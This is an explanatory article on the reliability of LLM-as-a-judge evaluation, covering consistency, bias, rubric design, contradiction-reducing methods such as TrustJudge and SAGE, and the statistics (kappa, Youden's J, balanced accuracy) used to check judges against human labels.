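# Making LLM judges reliable: consistency, bias and adaptation to new tasks

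## What an LLM judge is and what makes one reliable

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to grade or compare the outputs of AI systems. For example, a company that wants to know how often its new support chatbot answers correctly can pay people to read a thousand answers, or it can send each answer to another model with instructions for marking it. Researchers call the second method LLM-as-a-judge. It has become the usual way to evaluate language models on anything a simple program cannot check, but it is hard to know how far to trust the marks.

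### What goes in and what comes out

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as a formula:

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the item to judge, such as a question and a chatbot's answer. C is the context, which consists of the instructions, often a rubric (the written criteria the judge applies), and perhaps some worked examples. The sign ⊕ joins x and C into one prompt. P_LLM is the model, which generates text piece by piece according to probabilities. E is the resulting evaluation, which may be a score, a label, a choice between two answers or a sentence of criticism. A verdict is the judge's decision on one item.

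A judge includes its prompt as well as its model, so the same model with two different prompts makes two judges, which may disagree. Because the model samples its text from a probability distribution, one judge can also give different judgments on the same input from run to run.

Most judges either grade one answer at a time (pointwise judging) or pick the better of two answers (pairwise judging). Some pairwise prompts allow a tie. Both kinds of prompt can include a reference solution for the judge to compare answers against.

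### Why people use one

Before LLM judges, evaluators had two main options, expert graders and automatic metrics. Expert graders understood what they read, but they were slow and expensive, and they did not always agree. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. They are very fast, but a good answer worded differently from the reference scores badly, and an open-ended question may have no reference answer.

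LLM judges became common in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested whether a strong model could stand in for human graders (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on which answers were better. Then they gave the same comparisons to GPT-4. On the first turn, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

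That result did a lot to make LLM judges respectable, and it holds for what it measured, people's preferences among chat answers. Agreement ranged from about 70% when the competing models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. Developers often need a judge to choose between two versions of the same system, which tend to be closely matched.

### Where the verdicts go

Two LLM judges can each grade about as well as doctors and still produce benchmark scores that shouldn't be compared. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, has 48,000 grading criteria, and GPT-4.1 judges whether each answer meets them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a pipeline for building medical models, used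 Gemma-4-31B as the grader. Gemma's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was 0.698, against 0.672 for physicians. But when the team used Gemma to regrade a model that OpenAI had already scored, the result was 6.4 points lower on one part of the benchmark and higher on other parts.

Safety tests rely on judges in much the same way. A developer runs a model on thousands of prompts, and a judge labels each response as a policy violation or not. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the resulting violation rates directly inform decisions about whether to release a model.

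Developers can also use verdicts to train the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training pushes it toward those that earn a higher reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a way to get that reward by having a judge assess an answer against a checklist of criteria and turning the assessment into a single number. This extends training to tasks with no answer key, but it makes the outcome depend on the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges this dependence, although it argues overall that training tolerates a good deal of error in the rewards. Developers also use judges to filter synthetic training data, as the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes.

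Companies also use judges to check live products, usually alongside human reviewers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Only 31 people with deployed systems answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 52% used LLM judges and 74% used human review. In interviews with 20 teams, every team with a judge paired it with human reviewers. In one arrangement, the judge gives each response a confidence score, experts review the low-confidence ones, and staff recheck a random sample of the rest.

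### Three demands on a judge

Gu and colleagues organise the work of building a dependable judge around three demands:

- **Consistency:** the judge should give the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. It fails if an essay scores 8 out of 10 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon.
- **Bias mitigation:** features with no bearing on quality should not move the verdict. It fails if the judge prefers whichever answer comes first, even after someone swaps the two.
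- **Adaptation:** the judge should apply the standard that the task calls for. It fails if a judge that rates chat replies well passes a mathematical proof with a false step because the proof reads smoothly.

Bias toward the first answer can make a judge contradict itself when the answers are swapped, but it needs a different remedy from random inconsistency. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps when verdicts vary at random, but a biased judge will keep favoring the first answer however many times it sees the answers in the same order. Researchers have mostly worked on the three demands separately, although *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a single judge for all of them.

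### Stable verdicts and right verdicts

Gu and colleagues use "reliable" broadly, to cover agreement with human judgment as well as consistency. In the study of tests and measurements, "reliable" means only that an instrument gives stable results, and "valid" means that the results are right. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. The narrower meaning is worth keeping because it is quite easy to build an LLM judge that is consistent but wrong.

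*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that a judge can be consistent and still agree poorly with people. Two small models that run on local hardware, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average human rating at only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Both were too generous, LLaMA by 23 points on average. Disagreement among the nine human raters cannot explain the low correlations, since their ratings correlated with one another at 0.967. Both models are old and weak judges, so the size of the gap can't be used to predict how a current frontier model would perform.

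Stronger models show the same split. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 for test-retest reliability and position bias. Test-retest reliability is how far a judge agrees with itself when it judges the same items again. Position bias is measured on a scale where 0 means no lean and 0.5 means always picking the same position. A judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly but have a position bias of 0.5. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, at 0.992, and also the worst position bias, at 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of this split, at 0.988 and 0.125.

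Stability still matters, because an unstable judge cannot be right all the time. If a judge reverses its pass-or-fail verdict on an answer in a fifth of its runs, it is wrong about that answer in at least a fifth of them, whichever verdict is right. High reliability is therefore necessary for high validity, but only weak evidence of it.

### Measuring how often a judge is right

An invented example shows how the usual measures work. A chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are truly correct, and a judge passes or fails each one:

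| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Truly incorrect | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of truly correct answers that the judge passes, here 540/600 = 0.9. **Specificity** is the share of truly incorrect answers that it fails, here 280/400 = 0.7. This judge is better at recognising good answers than at catching bad ones, so it reports a pass rate of 66% when the true rate is 60%. You can correct this error after estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

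**Raw agreement** is the share of answers on which the verdict matches the truth, here (540 + 280)/1,000 = 82%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that passed every answer without reading it would score 60%.

**Cohen's kappa** allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. The truth is "correct" 60% of the time and the judge passes 66% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would match on a pass in 0.60 × 0.66 = 39.6% of cases and on a fail in 0.40 × 0.34 = 13.6%, for a total of 53.2%. With p_o for observed agreement and p_e for chance agreement:

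κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.82 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532) ≈ 0.62

The judge has covered about 62% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

**Youden's J** combines the two error rates directly:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6

J is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. Collot and colleagues show that when a judge is used to compare two systems, J is the factor by which it shrinks the true difference between them. If a share x of a system's answers is correct, the judge in this example passes 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) of them, or 0.3 + 0.6x. A second chatbot with 70% correct answers would therefore get a pass rate of 72%. The true gap between the chatbots is 10 points, but the gap in their pass rates is 6.

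Kappa and J are close here, but they behave differently when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes. If the same judge grades an easier batch, with 900 correct answers out of 1,000, raw agreement rises to 88%, because the judge is good at passing correct answers and there are more of them. Chance agreement also rises, to 77.2%, so kappa falls to about 0.47, while J stays at 0.6. Collot and colleagues conclude that J is the better measure for choosing a judge when the true labels are available. That seems right, though sensitivity and specificity can also change if the new answers are harder to assess. Kappa is still useful for comparing the judge with another fallible rater, such as a single human grader.

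### Four benchmarks for judges

All of these measures need a standard of what is right, and the main benchmarks for judges supply different ones:

- **MT-Bench**, from Zheng and colleagues, tests whether a judge picks the chatbot answer that human voters preferred.
- **JudgeBench**, from Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, with one answer objectively correct and the other subtly wrong.
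- **RewardBench**, from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one on prompts about chat, reasoning and safety.
- **LLMBar**, from Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often in a more attractive style.

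When JudgeBench came out, Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. That result is now outdated. In spring 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the correct label on 95.6% of the items, with a kappa of 0.875.

On MT-Bench, the same researchers found that judges that agreed with the human vote about 85% of the time had kappas near 0.48. They attributed this gap to chance agreement, but that explains only part of it. If the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally likely, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% excludes pairs that humans called ties, and the kappa probably includes them, which would account for much of the remaining gap.

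A judge's rank can also change sharply from one benchmark to another. Of the 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the 20th-highest on JudgeBench. Part of the reason is that kappas ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, so ranking fifth on MT-Bench meant little.

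## Choosing scores or comparisons, and writing the rubric

Before checking whether an LLM judge's verdicts are right, anyone building one has to decide whether it will score answers or compare them, and whether it can call a tie or give partial credit. They also have to decide whether to give it a reference answer, and whether to ask for one overall verdict or have it check a list of criteria. These choices can change the results more than switching models does.

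### Scores or comparisons

The purpose often determines whether to use scores or comparisons. A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot can use pairwise judging. A teacher marking homework needs pointwise scores, because the better of two answers may still be wrong. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists educational feedback and rubric-based grading among the uses that need absolute judgments. Scoring also takes fewer calls to the judge. Twenty answers take 20 calls to score, but comparing every pair takes 190, or 380 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

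Comparisons can pick up differences that scores miss. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two judges assess descriptions of a simulated lander's flights, and both were more accurate when comparing than when scoring. The stronger judge gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so half the pairs had equal scores. When it ranked the descriptions instead, only 2.7% of pairs tied.

That sensitivity is harmful when the difference is irrelevant. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, while keeping its content. The rewriting flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of those based on scores. When both answers followed the instructions equally well, scoring produced a tie 85–93% of the time, and pairwise comparison did so 2–7% of the time.

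Some of this may just be because a scale too coarse to separate different answers will also give equal answers the same mark. But when one answer really was worse and the researchers made it more assertive, comparisons picked the better answer much less often than before, while scores stayed about as accurate. The judges were Llama and Qwen models from 2024, so the exact rates may differ for current models.

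The advantage of comparing may also be smaller than it looks. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that it disappeared when each method was allowed its own base rate. This suggests that the scores ranked the papers in about the right order but were too high or too low overall, an error that a developer can correct with some human labels.

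### Ties, grades and reference answers

A judge with no tie option has to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges confidently picked winners between answers whose scores were statistically indistinguishable. A tie option avoids this, but judges differ in when they use it. In *MindTailor* (2026), pairs of judges gave the same label 66–76% of the time when ties counted as a label, and 82–91% on items that neither judge called a tie. The higher range leaves out many of the hard items, so it doesn't show that removing the tie option would make judges agree more.

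A yes or no seems to work better than partial credit for grading single criteria. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with human graders. The macro F1 score, which averages accuracy across the labels, was 0.72–0.76 with yes-or-no grades and 0.53–0.57 when partial credit was a third option. Part of that drop comes from the extra label, because a guess among three labels is right less often than a guess between two.

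Scales also need a pass mark, and models use scales differently. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models grade security reports from 1 to 5. Some of the reports had planted flaws. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

Finer grades are more useful in training, where the judge has to separate answers of similar quality. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, and models trained with the ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. But the stronger of the two judges, gpt-oss-20b, became less accurate in all four of its settings, as measured by agreement with a majority vote of three larger models, not with people.

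A reference answer helps most when a question has one right answer. For such questions in *GIM*, a benchmark of reasoning problems from Meta (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), the judge compares the response with a stored solution and accepts equivalents, such as ½ for 0.5. A single reference is riskier for open-ended questions, because the judge may mark down a good answer that takes a different approach. Most GIM problems therefore have a rubric that breaks the ideal response into separate criteria, with a median of six.

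### Writing a rubric the judge can apply

Many judging prompts name the qualities of a good answer without defining them. One prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asks for a score from 0 to 100 based on helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, but the judge has to decide what a complete answer contains.

Suppose a customer asks a support chatbot for a refund on headphones that broke after 40 days. The company gives refunds for 30 days and free repairs for a year. Here are two rubrics for the chatbot's answer:

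| Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|
| The answer is accurate. | It tells the customer that the 30-day refund period has ended. |
| The answer is helpful. | It tells the customer that the warranty covers a free repair. |
| The answer is complete. | It asks for the order number needed to start the repair. |
| The answer is appropriate. | It offers no other remedy, such as a replacement. |

Patel and his colleagues asked their experts for criteria that each test one thing, do not overlap and together cover the whole answer. A judge should also be able to apply each criterion without looking anything up, as in their example, "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters". If the criterion left out the number, a judge could pass an answer that gave the wrong length.

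Breaking a task into small criteria does not guarantee that judges will agree, and the choice of criteria seems to matter more than their number. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 78.5% of criterion verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. Kappa was lowest, at 0.48, for criteria marked as nice to have. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 19 judges and found 76.7% agreement on which answer was better overall and 76.5% across 87 specific attributes. Agreement rose to 81.0% when limited to a core set of 20 attributes, which the researchers had selected partly because individual judges applied them consistently.

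It also helps to ask the judge about one criterion per call, though this costs more. When Zhang and colleagues put all the criteria into a single call, accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and the smaller judge became more lenient.

### How a rubric becomes too strict

Asgari and colleagues found that the content of a rubric mattered far more than the choice of judge. They graded the same security reports with two checklists, and a report had to satisfy every check to pass. Claude Sonnet passed 95.8% of the correct reports when using six hand-written checks per task, but only 4.2% when using twelve checks written by Claude Opus. Every flawed report failed under both checklists, and changing the judge model moved the pass rates by only a few points.

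Opus's checks failed good reports because they required things the task didn't, such as advice to disable anonymous access. When Sonnet was asked for a free-form verdict without a checklist, it passed every correct report but also every report that had missed a planted finding.

Checks that are each reasonable can together reject many correct answers. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct answers, and these errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of correct answers will pass all ten. In the headphones example, a check that the chatbot apologises would fail some good answers. One remedy is to relax the passing rule. When the researchers allowed one failed check on another model-written rubric, the pass rate for correct reports rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. However, a flawed answer that fails only one check will then pass too.

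The same problem appeared on RAGTruth, a set of answers that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source text. With an overall verdict, the judge passed 80.6% of the faithful answers and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. Ten generic checks lowered the first figure to 41.2% and raised the second to 95.0%, so Youden's J fell from 0.69 to 0.36.

Asking a model to improve the rubric can make it worse. After Opus had revised the hand-written checklist four times, the pass rate for correct reports fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another. Revision worked much better with a small set of labels: after Opus saw 36 labelled reports and revised a model-written rubric once, the pass rate rose from 5.6% to more than 80%, with no drop in the number of incorrect reports caught.

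Labels also help show which checks to keep. Asgari and colleagues divide each failed report equally among the checks that failed it, so if two checks fail a report, each gets half. The share counts as credit if the report was flawed and as blame if it was correct. A check should stay if it is the only one that catches a particular flawed report. A check that gets blame and catches no flawed report that the others miss is a good candidate for removal. A check can also score zero only because the labelled set has no example of the flaw it looks for.

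### When verdicts contradict each other

A judge may give answer A a 4 and answer B a 3, then prefer B when it compares the two directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls this score-comparison inconsistency. It also counts cases where the scores are equal but the judge prefers one answer in the comparison, and cases where the scores differ but the comparison is a tie.

Such conflicts are common when answers are close. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the answer with the higher average score also won the direct comparison. With GPT-5-Chat as the judge, it did in 77.7% of easy pairs but only 41.5% of hard ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 68.5% and 32.5%. Many of the failures on hard pairs probably occurred because the two answers had equal scores.

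Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another. A judge's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, the preferences form a cycle and the three cannot be ranked. Wang and colleagues also count it as a violation of transitivity when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie. This can be sensible, since two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

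Violations of transitivity matter for leaderboards that compare every model with one fixed baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found violations in 4–8% of cases with GPT-4-Turbo and 21–23% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The ranking of models changed with the choice of baseline.

Their solution was to compare every model with every other and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results. This gives each competitor a strength θ, chosen so that the predicted chances of winning fit the observed results as well as possible:

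P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. This modest gain required many more comparisons, although the researchers also designed a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because it matches each new model mainly against opponents of similar strength.

Cycles now look rare. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) had six small judges, including GPT-5.4 mini, compare school texts and student essays. Cycles made up 0.0% of the triples for every judge. Triples in which two pairs tied and the third had a winner made up between 3.6% and 29.3%, so most of the contradictions came from ties between similar texts.

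### How TrustJudge reduces contradictions

Training can make a judge's scores and comparisons agree, as *FairJudge* attempts, but TrustJudge needs no training. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to every possible grade before writing one. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a judge grading a travel blog post puts about 62% on a 3 and 38% on a 4. An ordinary judge would report a 3 and discard the probabilities.

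TrustJudge scores an answer in four steps:

1. It asks for a grade on a fine scale, such as 100 points instead of 5.
2. It reads the probability of each grade and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each grade by its probability and adds the results, which gives the expected score.
4. It converts the expected score back to the original scale.

The paper's formula for the second step applies a function called softmax to the probabilities themselves, which would flatten them. The accompanying text describes applying it to logits, the raw values behind the probabilities, which would not. The example below follows the text and, for simplicity, stays on a 5-point scale:

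| | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Most likely grade | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.20 |
| Answer B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 |

Answer A's expected score is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.20. An ordinary judge gives both answers a 4, which conflicts with any pairwise verdict except a tie. The expected scores put A ahead, so they agree with the pairwise verdict if A wins the comparison.

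For comparisons, TrustJudge shows the judge the two answers in both orders and adds up the probabilities of each outcome. Suppose the probabilities for A, B and a tie are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 in one order, and 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 in the other. The usual method records a tie because the two orders give different winners. TrustJudge chooses A because the totals are 0.95 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.25 for a tie. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to the model.

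They tested the method on questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. The second results column shows the share of five-answer sets with at least one transitivity violation:

| Judge | Score-comparison conflicts | Sets with transitivity violations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65% → 29.15% | 54.69% → 17.76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73% → 23.75% | 37.03% → 8.46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32% → 14.89% | 15.22% → 4.40% |
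| GPT-4o | 27.95% → 22.60% | 24.33% → 6.01% |

These reductions are large, but they partly result from how the researchers count contradictions. Equal scores and pairwise ties cause many of the contradictions, and TrustJudge produces fewer of both. Accuracy improved less. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of pairwise verdicts that matched the labels rose from 80.42% to 81.61%. A tie counted as wrong whenever one response was labeled the winner.

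Most of the improvement in scoring also seems to come from using the probabilities at all. G-Eval, an earlier method that does this, already cut the conflicts for Llama 3.1 70B to 15.77%. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that using the spread of grades usually beat taking the single most likely one, and that the best score range varied with the judge and the dataset.

TrustJudge needs the model's token probabilities, which not every provider offers. Without them, a developer can run the judge several times and average the scores, which approximates the expected score but costs more.

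### SAGE tests judges without human labels

If contradictions reveal a bad judge, it should be possible to find bad judges without asking people which answers are right. Feng and colleagues built SAGE to do this, using 650 questions with six answers each. The answers in the easy set come from six models of very different ability. Those in the hard set all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, making 19,500 judgments per set. Feng and colleagues say this costs less than $7 with a cheap model.

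SAGE reports two numbers:

- **Intra-pair instability** is the share of pairs for which the judge's preference changes when the answers swap places.
- **Weak total order violation** is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

Of the 13 general-purpose models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable, with an instability of 7.2% on the easy set and 25.0% on the hard set. GPT-5-Chat had 14.3% and 43.6%. The paper's abstract gives a failure rate of nearly a quarter on difficult cases for both models, but that figure matches only Gemini's result.

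The second number adds less information than it seems to, because every pair with an unstable preference needs at least one changed verdict before any consistent ranking is possible. For Gemini on the hard set, unstable pairs account for at least 15 × 0.250 = 3.75 of the 4.08 changes needed per question. Contradictions across three or more answers account for at most the other 0.33.

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges were changing their criteria from pair to pair. They had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for all 15 pairs, which reduced instability by 16.1%. In a small test, people had an instability of 33.2% on hard pairs, but different people judged the two orders, so this figure includes disagreement between people as well as inconsistency within one person.

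The main objection to SAGE is that coherent verdicts, like stable ones, can still be wrong. A judge that always chose the longer answer would get a nearly perfect result. Feng and colleagues reply that logical violations set a minimum on the number of errors, and that SAGE scores track error rates on human-labelled benchmarks, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 across the 13 models. The first point is true, but a judge with no violations can still make many errors. The correlations show that better models tend to be more coherent, which doesn't rule out a coherent judge with bad criteria. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found a similar problem with agreement among judges. After an editor model rewrote the parts of a rubric that a panel of judges had disagreed on, the judges agreed more with one another but no more with people.

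Brocai and Becker make the opposite objection, that an incoherent judge can still be useful. When two texts are almost equally good, a reversed verdict does little harm to the final ranking. When pairs of school texts were swapped, Gemma 3 4B kept the same preference in only 22% of them, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking, at 0.676 and 0.691. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on pairs that people had rated far apart, but overall consistency did not significantly predict it. Finding those pairs requires human ratings, which SAGE was meant to avoid.

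## Checking the judge against human labels

A judge can be perfectly coherent and still be wrong, so sooner or later people have to label some of the items it judges. The check has four steps:

1. Draw items from the task that the judge will do in practice.
2. Have two or more people label each item without seeing the judge's verdict.
3. Measure how far the people agree with one another.
4. Compare the judge's verdicts with the people's labels, using a statistic that suits the labels.

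A quick test can rule out an unusable judge before anyone pays for human labels. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, every judge first scored 30 invented items, half clearly good and half clearly bad. To pass, a judge had to produce readable output almost every time, never score the bad item in a pair above the good one, and give both items the same score in at most one pair.

### Drawing the items

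The sample should include answers from every system the judge will grade, since a judge may misread one model's style more than another's. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, drew 320 responses spread across models, tasks, subject areas and kinds of challenge. An expert labelled them using the same codebook as in the judge's prompt.

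A large set of verdicts can come from a small set of questions. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers checked 200 verdicts on single criteria, but these came from five models' answers to 11 questions. A judge that misreads one criterion may make the same error on all five answers, so 200 such verdicts carry less information than 200 from separate questions. Even with independent items, a 90% agreement rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for 100 items and 2 points for 1,000.

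Rare outcomes need larger samples. If 8% of responses break a safety policy, a random sample of 200 will contain about 16 violations, too few to tell whether the judge catches 60% of them or 80%. An evaluator can label extra responses that the judge flagged, but then has to weight the counts to match the proportions of flagged and unflagged responses in the full data. Otherwise, the violations that the judge missed are underrepresented, and the judge's sensitivity looks too high.

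### Keeping the labels independent

Annotators who see the judge's verdict may become more likely to agree with it. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write bug-finding tools, had three people label each item without showing them the judge's labels, its reasons or the name of the model under test.

When voters disagreed with GPT-4 about two chatbot answers, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgment. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The experiment can't show whether they were persuaded by points they had missed or by a fluent explanation.

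In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations, annotators also reviewed their disagreements with the judge and accepted many of its labels. The paper rightly treats this review as a supplement to the independent labels. Reviewing only the disagreements can raise the agreement rate but never lower it, because nobody rechecks the items on which the judge and the annotator made the same mistake.

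### When people disagree with each other

If people can't agree on the labels, there is no clear standard for the judge to meet. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), two annotators checked 100 cases in which a model had reported a dispute over whether a research idea was new. They agreed on whether the dispute was genuine in 81 cases (kappa 0.62), on whether the model had found the right earlier paper in 73 (kappa 0.47), and on the type of dispute in 52 (kappa 0.40). The researchers dropped the dispute-type label. A third annotator then labeled every case on which the first two had disagreed, without seeing their labels. By majority vote, 40 of the 100 cases had both a genuine dispute and the right earlier paper.

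Agreement was far worse in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy. Human raters assigning outcome labels to 90 items reached a kappa of only 0.17. Two frontier models from different companies agreed with each other at 0.60, so validating the judge against another model would have made it look fairly reliable. The models' agreement with the human experts was 0.17 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that the next version needs fewer labels, each with checkable criteria, and that people must agree on them before anyone scores a judge.

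Evaluators often treat the agreement between people as the target for the judge. On *BLUEX v2*, the two reviewers had a kappa of 0.82 with each other, while the judge had 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other. The judge was clearly a worse grader than a second person would have been. Most of its errors were passing answers that the reviewers had failed. *BLUEX v2* calls this leniency preferable to strictness for a benchmark that ranks models, but wrongly passing bad answers narrows the gap between two models just as much as wrongly failing good ones.

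Even when a judge agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, the labels may still be poor. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge and two experts labelled what a chatbot did with its original claim as "maintained", "modified", "abandoned" or "replaced". The judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.52, and the second expert's was 0.54. Merging "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced" raised the judge's kappa to 0.67. Much of the disagreement had been over how far a claim had changed, which people also found hard to decide.

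This comparison can also easily favor the judge unfairly if the judge is compared with a majority vote while people are compared with one another. Suppose three people each label yes-or-no items correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of them will agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the items, and their majority vote will be right about 94% of the time. A judge that is also right 85% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, will agree with that majority on about 81% of the items. It then seems to agree with people better than they agree with one another, though it is only as accurate as each of them.

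*DeepSurvey* (2026), which describes a system for writing literature surveys, avoids this by comparing individuals with individuals. The judge's kappa with a human expert averaged 0.65, and the experts' kappa with one another averaged 0.70. The researchers also replaced one expert on the panel with the judge and measured the whole group's agreement. It was 0.640 in the combination they highlight, compared with 0.658 for the all-human panel.

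### Choosing the statistic

Raw agreement is most misleading when one label is rare. Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 responses, of which 83 break a safety policy. The table adds kappa, calculated from their counts, and a third judge that never flags anything:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| Safe responses passed, of 917 | 784 | 848 | 917 |
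| Raw agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 |

By raw agreement, the useless judge wins. Kappa exposes it but still prefers B to A, as does F1, which ignores the safe responses that a judge correctly passes. **Balanced accuracy** is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it gives the 83 violations as much weight as the 917 safe responses:

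balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 = (J + 1) / 2

Balanced accuracy always ranks judges in the same order as J. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting it because people are familiar with a scale from 0 to 1. They also like that it doesn't depend on which label counts as "positive". Precision, the share of flagged items that really are violations, does depend on that choice.

A simulation tested this advice on 100,000 evaluations, each with three judges and five models to rank. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best one 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for raw agreement and 61.7% for F1. More labels helped up to about 1,000 or 2,000 and made little difference after that. The simulation drew the judges' error rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than guessing. Real candidate judges are usually closer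 in quality and harder to tell apart.

With a limited number of responses, judges A and B would detect a real difference between two models' violation rates about equally well. A's measured gap would be about 25% larger than B's, but its extra false alarms make its measured rates about 24% noisier when violations are this rare. A is the better choice if missing a violation would be serious, and B if every flag takes up a reviewer's time. Sensitivity and specificity should therefore appear next to any single score.

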